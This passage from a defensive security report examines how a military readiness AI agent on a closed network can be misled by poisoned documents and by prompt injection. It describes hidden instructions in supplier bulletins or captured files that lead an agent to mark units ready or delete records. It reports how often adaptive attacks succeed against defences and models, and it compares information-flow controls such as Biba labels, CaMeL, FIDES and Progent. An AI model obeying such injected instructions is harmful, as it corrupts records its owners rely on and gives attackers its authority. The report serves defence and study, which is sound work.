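The PRA-RAG figure comes from counting the 120 subsets of three that ten documents can form. One corrupt document leaves 84 clean subsets, which is more than half, but two leave only 56. ReliabilityRAG's one-fifth result strictly applies only to large numbers of documents and requires the contradiction check to make few errors. The checking model that Shen and colleagues used scored about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones, so a limit that assumes a perfect check is not reliable in practice.

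All three methods assume that honest documents mostly agree, which is often untrue of maintenance records. In the log for truck 14, two older entries list the truck as fit and the latest lists it as unfit. A vote would wrongly return "fit" even with no attacker. Voting suits questions with a stable answer, such as how often a truck needs inspection. For a truck's current status, software should use the latest valid entry.

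Answering from each passage separately also fails when the evidence is spread across documents. For example, one record may give a truck's gearbox part number and another may list the recalled part numbers, but neither alone shows that the truck has a recalled gearbox. Putting more passages in each group makes the model more likely to see both records, but it leaves fewer votes, so fewer corrupt passages can change the result.

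### Three reports, or one report three times

Counting the documents that support a claim is a reliable way to judge it only if the documents are independent. Suppose the readiness agent's library contains three public reports that a strike has closed the gearbox factory. Before reading them, an analyst gives this claim a 20% probability. The analyst also judges that an independent report of a closure is four times as likely if the factory has closed as if it hasn't.

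The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, and each independent report multiplies them by four:

- one report: 1/4 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%
- three independent reports: 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, a probability of 16/17, or about 94%
- three copies of one report: 1/4 × 4 = 1, still 50%

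The copies add no evidence because the other two websites would have repeated the story whether or not it was true. An analyst who mistook ten copies for independent reports would end up more than 99.99% certain the story was true, based on a single article.

Repetition can also mislead language models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events, attributed to different kinds of source. The models generally preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences. Even a model with this training could mistake three articles for independent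 sources if they reworded the same news agency story without naming the agency.

Provenance records have to show which sources relied on others, as well as where each file came from. Comparing hashes would catch exact copies but not reworded articles. Each imported report needs a field listing the earlier reports it relied on and who made the original observation. The retrieval software could then group reports by original source and count each group as one source. If nobody can trace an article's source, the field should read "unknown" and the software should not count the article as independent confirmation. The agent's own earlier tables need to be recorded and grouped the same way, or a search could return them as apparent confirmation of their own contents.

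### Accurate instruments and false conclusions

Observations can depend on each other even when nobody copies anything. Suppose a fuel depot has a tank with three level sensors, and each sensor signs its readings. A thief drains the diesel and refills the tank with water. All three sensors correctly report a full tank, and an honest clerk sends a supply message that the company has enough fuel. Three sensors are no better than one against this theft, because they all measure only the level of the liquid. Testing a sample from the tank would give independent evidence of whether it holds diesel.

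Every reading at the depot is genuine, whereas Stuxnet showed the plant's operators recorded readings in place of the real ones. Signed and time-stamped readings might have exposed that replay.

No cryptographic check or access rule can solve this problem. If the tank really did contain diesel, the sensors would produce the same readings and the clerk would send the same message. Any check that examines only the message must therefore give the same result in both cases. This applies to hashes, signatures, permissions and filters, and to a language model given only the message. Telling the two cases apart requires another observation of the tank.

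Being able to identify uncertain messages would help the agent. Raj Dasgupta, a scientist at the Naval Research Laboratory, told a defence conference that people can manage data they know is bad by discarding it (GovCIO Media, *AI’s Role in National Security Hinges on Data Quality*). He considers data of unknown quality the main problem.

Intelligence analysts have long graded such data. In a scheme common among NATO forces, they rate the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge, which keeps unknown quality separate from poor quality. The best credibility grade requires confirmation from independent sources, so three copies of one article wouldn't earn it. The depot's sensors might get an A for their record, but their reading would get only a 3, "possibly true", until someone samples the fuel.

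An agent could use these grades if they stayed attached to each passage and ordinary software enforced a rule about them, for example that no unit becomes "ready" on the basis of a single report graded below B2. Leaving the model to weigh the grades would be riskier, because the models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests made little use of plain dates. Grading also takes analysts' time, so a unit with a thousand records a night would have to grade its regular sources in advance and individual reports only when they could change a unit's status. A patient adversary could exploit the advance grades. Park and colleagues warn that someone could build up credibility with harmless contributions before planting a false one, and the source might already be graded A by then.

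## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

A document with no false facts can still carry a prompt injection, such as the mechanic's remark that the whole company should be listed as ready. The attack works because of how a language model receives its input.

### One sequence of tokens

Each night, ordinary software assembles the input for the readiness agent's model. It starts with the owners' instructions, such as which table to fill in and what counts as ready, then adds maintenance records and passages from the library to form a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until it has finished an answer or a request to use a tool. Any earlier token can affect the calculation, whether it came from the owners or from a supplier's PDF.

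Developers usually mark where the instructions end and a document begins, and they train the model to give the instructions priority. This makes the model less likely to obey commands hidden in a document, but nothing in the model prevents it from doing so.

An attack is indirect when the attacker has no access to the AI system and only writes something that the system will later process. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's AI system approve it. On a closed network, indirect attacks matter more than direct ones, because outsiders can't log in and type to the agent themselves.

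### Why database injection had a cure

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection after the language that most databases use. Many websites built database commands by joining their own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it, which could reveal or change everything stored there. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

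Parameterised queries solved this problem. The program first sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it, such as "find the records for truck number __". It then sends the visitor's text separately, and the database treats that text only as a value to look up. Programmers no longer have to recognise malicious input, because nothing a visitor types can change the command.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be curable in the way SQL injection is. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, pointed out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token and makes no inherent distinction between the two. Detecting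 attacks, marking data and training the model to prefer its owners' instructions are all attempts to add that distinction.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difficulty of separating instructions from data to grammar. SQL's strict grammar lets software determine exactly which part of a query is the command, but ordinary language has no such rules. "These trucks should count as ready" could be a mechanic's opinion, a quotation from a manual or an order, depending on who wrote it and why.

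### An inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its authority. The readiness agent can write to the readiness table, but the gearbox maker can't. If the agent obeys an instruction in the gearbox maker's bulletin, the maker has in effect gained write access to the table.

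Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software by making it check whether the person behind each request has permission. A language model can't do this reliably because requests from different people arrive mixed together in its input. David C therefore considers the weakness inherent, and advises owners to assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. He recommends concentrating on fixed rules outside the model that limit its actions. He adds that the task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

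### Whether a different design could separate them

The NCSC's argument depends on the premise that current models process instructions and data in the same way. Designers could change that, and David C allows for this by writing that the problem "may" never be solved.

One approach, StruQ, keeps the standard design but puts instructions and data in separate marked sections. It trains the model on examples in which it should ignore any instructions in the data section. StruQ has performed poorly in tests against determined attackers.

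A more ambitious approach changes how the model represents its input. A model converts each token to a list of numbers before processing it, and a word normally starts with the same numbers wherever it appears. In 2025 Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed ASIDE, a design that rotates the numbers for every token of data. The word "ready" in a supply message then starts with different numbers from the same word in the owners' instructions. Models trained this way separated instructions from data better than ordinary models. An attacker can't fake the difference with clever wording, because software outside the model decides which tokens to rotate.

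This weakens the premise but doesn't provide the equivalent of a parameterised query, which lets a database keep a value away from the machinery that runs commands. A language model can't keep a report away from the machinery that writes its answer, because the answer is supposed to depend on the report. ASIDE gives the model a reliable signal about where each token came from, but the model still has to learn from examples how to use that signal, and it may fail on text unlike those examples.

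Completely separating instructions from data might not even be desirable. The genuine gearbox bulletin contains an instruction to inspect the gearbox every 14,000 kilometres, which the agent should apply when it works out which trucks are ready. The agent has to follow the manufacturer's instructions on inspections but ignore any on whether a company is ready. A boundary between instructions and data can't make that distinction, because the distinction depends on what each source has the authority to decide. A perfect boundary also wouldn't stop a false statement that contains no instruction from misleading the agent.

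### How hidden instructions reach a closed network

Much of what the readiness agent reads comes from people who have no account on its network. Suppliers write messages about parts, allied forces send reports on shared equipment, and staff import public articles. Other agents on classified networks might read documents captured from an adversary. An adversary that expects its laptops or papers to be captured could add instructions for the software that will search them. The import filters remove programs and scripts but let ordinary sentences through.

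An air gap limits what an injected instruction can achieve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes contests in which attackers tried to make agents leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The gap hinders leaks, but an agent can still delete records or write a false status with its normal permissions. An instruction that the agent saves in its memory could also affect its work on later nights.

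Staff can also bring hidden instructions past the owners' defences, many of which treat whatever the user types as trusted. If an officer pastes a paragraph from a partner's report into a question, these defences treat it like the officer's own words, and the software has no record that it came from elsewhere.

### Filters and training against determined attackers

Researchers have proposed many ways to make models resist prompt injection, and most looked successful when first published. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around a model's safety limits. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

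The original tests mostly used fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker study each defence and adapt to it. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result, kept what worked best and tried again. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, including many for which the reported success rate had been near zero.

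Two of the defences change only the model's input. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. Human competitors also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

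Training the model did not solve the problem either. Narisetty and colleagues report that adapted attacks succeeded between 80% and nearly 100% of the time against StruQ. Against SecAlign, another trained defence, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on one set of tests and 88% on another. Filters also missed attacks. Attention Tracker, which monitors the model's attention to detect attacks, separated them from harmless text perfectly on standard tests but missed 69% of the attacks in a different set.

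These rates are for a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had large amounts of computing power and knew the defence, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Few outsiders could attack an agent on SIPRNet this way. For a government buyer, the gap between the two kinds of test matters more than the exact percentages. An acceptance test that used a published list of attacks would have approved spotlighting, because only 1% of those attacks succeeded.

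### Success rates for recent models

Developers have also trained their commercial models to resist injection, and the best have improved quickly. The security firm Gray Swan tests these models with attacks from its public competitions. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Rates for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%.

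On a newer Gray Swan benchmark, by September 2026 attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of other companies' models, and in 24% to 53% against most of the rest. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the comparison and has an interest in it. The difference still matters to the Pentagon, which has moved its Maven work from Claude to other companies' models. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, though Opus 5 was less resistant than Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

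The two years' figures come from different tests, so they don't measure the improvement exactly. Even one model's score can change considerably when the test changes. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 within fifteen attempts. By September, after Gray Swan's benchmark had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%.

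A stronger attacker makes a much larger difference. Gray Swan also has software that learns to attack a set of 40 coding tasks and then makes 200 attempts on each. The older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5 and at least once on 27 of the 40 tasks. A newer version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts and at least once on all 40 tasks. Against Fable 5.1, the success rate per attempt rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers rarely know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it.

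Requests sent to Fable 5.1 may be answered by a different model. When a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking, Anthropic's service passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the newer attacker's successes against "Fable 5.1" came when Opus 4.8 was answering. The owners of an isolated network need to know whether their copy also redirects requests and, if so, test both models.

Safeguards around the model reduce the risk further. One scans incoming text for hidden instructions, and another blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. Scanning alone cut the newer attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. With both in place, no attack succeeded in 110 web-browsing scenarios. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a similar result for Opus 5, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios.

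Zero failures in 110 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% on similar scenarios. The attackers had developed their attacks against an earlier model, not against these safeguards, so this was closer to the fixed tests that Nasr and colleagues criticised. Both safeguards are separate software in the supplier's products, so a government that imports only the model's weights gets neither.

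Newer models are not always better at resisting prompt injection. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking it. The researchers criticized Anthropic for disclosing this under a reassuring headline, and they found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Operators of classified networks should therefore repeat their injection tests each time they replace a model.

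### Why repeated attempts are not independent

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

For Opus 4.5, with p = 0.047, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were lower, and the same is true of later tests:

| Test, without extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
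|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, older attacker | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which also reported that all 200 attempts against the same model failed in a restricted coding environment. This contrast helps explain the table, because the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some situations are much easier to attack than others, which an average doesn't show.

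Suppose an attack on Opus 4.5 could never work in 37% of the test cases and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The average success rate for one attempt would be 4.7%. Ten attempts would succeed in about 34% of cases and a hundred in 63%, very close to the measured rates. This example shows how a success rate can level off well below 100%. After the first few dozen attempts, the attack would already have worked in nearly all the vulnerable cases, and most of the remaining cases would be resistant. Other mixtures could produce similar numbers, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of the cases were safe.

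Attempts are also related because attackers reuse ideas. If a model ignores one version of an attack, it will probably ignore a slightly reworded version too. But an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, and the formula would then understate the risk.

A levelling-off at 63% would do little to reassure the readiness agent's owners, because an average over other tasks doesn't show whether theirs is among the resistant ones. They would have to test the agent with its own instructions, tools and types of document.

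### How isolation limits repeated attempts

An outside attacker can't easily make a hundred attempts on the readiness agent, because someone has to import each attempt and the attacker never sees the table. The attacker's chance of success is therefore closer to the rate for one attempt than the rate for a hundred.

This advantage shrinks if attackers practise on the public version of the model, and even practice on a different model can help them. Gray Swan chose the 1,804 attacks in its benchmark partly because they worked on several models. In the web-browsing tests, attacks that people had developed against Opus 4.7 also succeeded against the newer Opus 5 in 7 of 110 scenarios when Opus 5's safeguards were off.

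Attackers who practise outside the network also deprive its defenders of a warning. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed attempts may show up as failed tool calls. If they refine it on a public model, the network's owners may see only the finished version.

A planted document can also give the attacker repeated attempts with no further work. If the readiness agent retrieves the same supplier bulletin every night, its model processes the hidden instruction 365 times a year, each time among slightly different records. At a success rate of 0.1% per reading, the formula gives a 31% chance of at least one success in a year. These readings are far from independent, so most such documents would probably never work and a few would work often. But a single success could be enough if it came the night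 before the commander needed the table.

The owners can reduce this repetition by having the agent extract the inspection interval from the bulletin once and reuse the stored number after a person has checked it.

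## Rules enforced outside the model: tracking which data may influence which action

A language model can't reliably separate instructions from data, but ordinary software can limit what the model does. The readiness agent's model can't write directly to the readiness table. It produces text that requests a tool call, and another program carries out or rejects the request.

A program that checks every such request against fixed rules is called a reference monitor. Anderson proposed the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which MITRE produced for the Air Force, lists three properties that a monitor needs. It must check every access, nobody without authority may be able to alter it, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces its rules. A short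 program that compares labels can meet the third requirement, but a second language model would not, because nobody can prove how it will respond. The first property is easy to lose in practice. If an old maintenance script can also write to the readiness table, an attacker can use the script to bypass the monitor.

The readiness agent needs rules that depend on what it has read, as well as a list of permissions, because a hidden instruction can cause it to misuse its permission to write to the table.

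### Biba's integrity rules

Biba's model assigns an integrity level to every program and every piece of data. The level of a piece of data reflects how much damage sabotaging it would do. MITRE's report gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many people have harmless reasons to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so very few people should be able to change it.

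The strict version of the model has two main rules. If i(s) is the level of a program and i(d) is the level of some data, then

- the program may read the data only if i(s) ≤ i(d)
- the program may write the data only if i(d) ≤ i(s)

The first rule keeps bad data away from trusted programs, and the second stops less trusted programs from changing important data. Under these rules, an agent trusted to write the readiness table could never read an imported bulletin. The bulletin couldn't corrupt the table, but the table would also lack the inspection interval that the supply officer imported the bulletin for.

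The low-water-mark version lets a program read anything, but the program drops to the level of the least trusted data it has read:

i<sub>new</sub>(s) = min(i(s), i(d))

As before, a program can write only to data at or below its current level. When it reads lower-level data, its own level drops to match. Biba proved that under these rules information can't rise in level, however many programs pass it along. Text from a public website therefore can't reach the official table through another agent's summary.

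With only two levels, trusted and untrusted, part of the readiness agent's night might look like this:

| Step | Level of the data | Agent's level afterwards | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the owners' instructions | Trusted | Trusted | Allow |
| Read the signed status of truck 14 | Trusted | Trusted | Allow |
| Write the row for truck 14 | Trusted | Trusted | Allow |
| Read the imported gearbox bulletin | Untrusted | Untrusted | Allow |
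| Write the row for truck 15 | Trusted | Untrusted | Block |

The monitor doesn't examine the bulletin's text. It would block the write after any bulletin, including a genuine one, so clever wording doesn't help an attacker.

Before an agent can use the bulletin, somebody has to endorse part of it by making a deliberate, recorded decision to treat that part as trusted. A supply officer could phone the manufacturer, confirm the interval of 14,000 kilometres and enter that number in a trusted field. The officer should endorse only the number, because the rest of the document might contain a hidden instruction. Endorsing the number doesn't restore the agent's integrity level, which fell when it read the bulletin. Biba noted that a lowered program can recover only by starting again, so the owners would have to open a new session in which the model receives the endorsed number and never sees the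 bulletin.

MITRE's report describes the low-water mark's behavior as "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose write access to its own work by reading a lower-integrity file. The order of steps also matters. The agent could write truck 14's row only because it did so before opening the bulletin.

### Why a secrecy marking can't double as an integrity label

The best-known secrecy rules grew out of *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) and are the reverse of Biba's. A program s may read data d only if c(d) ≤ c(s), and may write to d only if c(s) ≤ c(d), where c is the secrecy level. An agent cleared for Secret may read unclassified documents but may not write to them, so information moves only upward. The one-way link that carries files from the low side to the high side enforces the same direction in hardware.

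Integrity rules forbid the upward flow of data that secrecy rules allow. Moving a public bulletin up to SIPRNet can't leak anything, but the bulletin can mislead every program that reads it there.

Suppose the owners used the classification as the integrity level too, to save effort. To read a document, the agent would need c(d) ≤ c(s) for secrecy and c(s) ≤ c(d) for integrity. Both hold only when the levels are equal, and the same is true for writing. A Secret-level agent could then read and write only Secret data, so it couldn't use unclassified imports. Biba reached the same conclusion about the transport database, since no single level could let everyone read it but almost nobody change it.

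Giving each item separate classification and integrity labels solves this. The gearbox bulletin would be unclassified and untrusted, and a signed maintenance entry would be Secret and trusted. A document from a captured laptop might be Top Secret and untrusted. The agent could read whatever its clearance allowed, and the integrity labels on what it had read would then limit what it could do.

Tracking integrity requires a second label on every document, which somebody has to choose and every program has to carry correctly. A mistake in either label can block legitimate work. Organisations may also neglect the less familiar label. According to MITRE's report, Pentagon policy in the 1970s already called for controls on data integrity, but people had interpreted it as a policy about leaks.

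Biba suggested giving each person the same level for secrecy and integrity, because someone trusted not to leak secrets is unlikely to sabotage them. That is a reasonable assumption about most cleared staff, though not about a malicious insider. It doesn't hold for a language model, because an agent with no route to the outside may be safe to trust with secrets and still be easy to mislead.

Labels can also be more detailed than two levels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list people. A secrecy label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label lists who may have written it. When an agent combines two items x and y,

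- readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If American and Australian staff may read one record, and American and British staff may read another, only the Americans may read a row based on both. The integrity label lists possible authors, so the label for a row based on a mechanic's entry and a supplier's bulletin includes both the mechanic and the supplier. Combining data never adds readers or removes possible authors, so it never makes a label less restrictive.

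### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the data

An agent under the low-water-mark rule loses its ability to write as soon as it opens an imported document. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed getting around this with two models. One plans the work and requests tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which has no tools, reads that text instead.

CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this idea. In the readiness agent it would work as follows:

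1. The planning model receives the owners' request and writes a complete program for the night's work before it sees any records.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the inspection interval, the interpreter gives the text to the second model, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
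5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the owners' policy. If the policy doesn't allow a value in that call, the interpreter refuses or asks a person.

A hidden instruction to delete the maintenance records would have no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the program contains no step that deletes anything. The second model might still follow a hidden instruction to return 40,000 instead of 14,000. But the tag would show that the number came from an imported document, so the policy could keep that number from affecting the table.

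The planning model has to write code that parses a tool's output before seeing any of that output. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, the owners therefore have to document the exact format of every tool's output in advance. This is a small, one-time job for a maintenance database with fixed fields, but it would be harder for allied reports that arrive in many layouts.

### FIDES: hiding text from the planner

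FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model work step by step instead of fixing the whole program at the start. Software labels each field of a tool's answer. If a field is less trusted than what the planner has read so far, the software stores the text and shows the planner only a placeholder, such as "bulletin_1". The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool without reading the text, so the planner's trust level doesn't drop.

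The policy can then set different rules for different parts of an action. For the readiness table, it could require that the choice of row and status depend only on trusted data, but allow untrusted text in a comments column.

Sometimes the planner needs to know what a hidden text contains to choose the next step. It can query an isolated second model and restrict the form of the answer, for instance to yes or no. Software enforces this by letting the second model output only the permitted words. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction, so the owners may decide to let the planner read it and continue. This is a form of endorsement, but nobody checks whether the answer is correct.

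The risk of a one-bit answer depends on the question. If the planner asks whether a bulletin mentions a certain gearbox, a false answer might send it to the wrong document. If it asks whether truck 14 is ready, a false answer is enough for an attack to succeed. Numeric answers are no safer, since a field that accepts 14,000 also accepts 40,000. Costa and colleagues did not include these restricted answers in their main tests, so their results don't show how well this kind of endorsement works.

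### Progent: checking each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between an existing agent and its tools, but doesn't track where data came from. Each of its rules names a tool and sets conditions on the tool's arguments. A rule might allow the readiness agent to write to the readiness table if the unit is on tonight's list and the status is "ready", "not ready" or "unknown". The checkpoint refuses any request that no rule allows and returns an error message so that the agent can carry on with its task.

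A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before it reads any outside data. It may propose new rules after each tool's answer, and by then a hidden instruction could have influenced it. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, therefore compares the new rules with the old ones. If A(P) is the set of requests that policy P allows, a change takes effect automatically only when

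A(P<sub>new</sub>) ⊆ A(P<sub>old</sub>)

In other words, the agent can lose permissions automatically but can't gain any without approval. The owners choose who or what gives the approval.

This guarantee holds only if the rules are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Rules for the readiness agent should be fairly easy to write because it does the same job every night. Its owners could write them once, have a second person review them and switch off automatic changes to them.

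### Noninterference

The strongest guarantee that a system of labels can give is noninterference. For integrity, it means that untrusted input has no effect on trusted output. Let P be the agent, x its trusted input, and u and u′ any two versions of its untrusted input. If T stands for the trusted part of the output, noninterference requires

T(P(x, u)) = T(P(x, u′))

The owners could replace the bulletin with any other text and the readiness table would come out the same. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, however, so two runs can differ even on identical input. The probabilistic version compares the chances of each result instead. For every possible table t,

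Pr[T(P(x, u)) = t] = Pr[T(P(x, u′)) = t]

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of this property for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value in LLMbda has a label, and the conversation with the model takes on the labels of everything the program sends to it. A program can copy a conversation for a side task and then discard the copy, or it can clear the conversation. These commands let programmers build for themselves the split between planner and reader that CaMeL and FIDES impose.

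The proof applies to every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running. Lean, a proof checker, verified the proof, which covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. The theorem does not guarantee that a run finishes, so a hostile bulletin might still prevent the agent from producing a table.

Full noninterference would also make the bulletin useless, because the owners want a correct inspection interval to affect the table. LLMbda therefore includes an explicit command for endorsement. An auditor can search a program for that command to find each place where untrusted data may become trusted. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing data for integrity doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

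FIDES is designed to protect secrets with a weaker guarantee than noninterference, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive because it would rule out most public actions once an agent had read anything secret. Their guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer could work out from the agent's choice of tools.

### How a label can miss an influence

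Labels can fail when untrusted data determines which steps a program skips. Suppose truck 14 has driven 20,000 kilometres since its last inspection. A program first sets the truck's status to "ready" and labels it trusted, then changes it to "not ready" if the distance exceeds the interval in the bulletin.

If the interval is the true 14,000 kilometres, the program changes the status and marks it as untrusted because an untrusted number caused the change. The monitor would then block the correct result. If the interval is the false 40,000, the program skips that line and the status stays "ready". The status also keeps its trusted label, although the false number decided the outcome, so the monitor would let the wrong result through.

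Garby and colleagues found the secrecy version of this gap in CaMeL, which updates a label only on the path the program takes. They also found a leak outside CaMeL's interpreter, where ordinary code reruns a program when an attempt fails and nothing tracks what the failures reveal. Repeated attempts can therefore leak a secret one bit at a time.

Both are side channels, which carry information by a route the rules don't cover. Narisetty and colleagues list others that CaMeL's designers reported, including one that uses error messages. Most of the examples concern secrets, and an air gap makes those harder to exploit because the attacker can't see what the agent does. The air gap doesn't help with the skipped line, which corrupts the table without sending anything out.

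### Results on standard tests

Researchers have mostly tested these systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with attacks hidden in the data that the agent reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

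Strict policies may reduce task completion by more than those 7 points. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed. An LLMbda agent with its checks always on completed about as many as CaMeL did without checks, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

FIDES also stopped every attack once its policies were on, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. However, it reduced task completion more than CaMeL did. With GPT-4o and no attacks, the undefended agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four groups. A basic agent with the same policies but nothing hidden from it completed 42%, and FIDES completed 50%. Many of the failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are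 meant to prevent.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on ordinary tasks, and on a second test set, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues represented a careless user by setting Progent to approve every policy expansion automatically. The solver's warnings therefore had no effect, and the 1.0% depends largely on how well a language model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions that needed review.

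*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) tests the low-water mark with ELBA, an agent that drops to the level of whatever source it reads. To keep the main agent useful, ELBA sends a second agent to read untrusted text. The second agent's level drops, but the main agent's level doesn't unless the main agent opens the result.

Recent models such as Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 resisted all of the standard attacks in this test without any policy, so those attacks could no longer be used to test whether the policies worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete failure of the model by replacing the reading agent's instructions with the attacker's. ELBA resisted all 735 of these attacks with each of four models, whereas up to 42% succeeded without the policies. The policies also blocked some legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed from 67–76%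 to 40–48%.

### Tasks that change along the way

AgentDojo suits systems that plan ahead. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. It adds 60 new tasks that all require this. In each one, the data also contains a helpful instruction that the agent must follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

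The results with GPT-4o were much worse than on AgentDojo:

| Defence on AgentDyn | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the other models either, and Progent's best result was 25%. CaMeL failed because it finalizes its program before it reads anything. Progent's rule-writing model had trouble choosing permissions from a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool.

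Two details make the result less damning. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own AgentDyn tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each group of tasks. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so CaMeL couldn't rely on human endorsement. Even so, a buyer shouldn't expect the 77% figure to hold for a different kind of work.

Producing the readiness agent's nightly table resembles the fixed tasks in AgentDojo, so a system like CaMeL could suit it. Investigating why a unit isn't ready would be closer to the tasks in AgentDyn, because each fault report might require the agent to query a different database. The owners would probably get better results by giving the two jobs to separate agents with separate permissions.

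### A small test with an adaptive attacker

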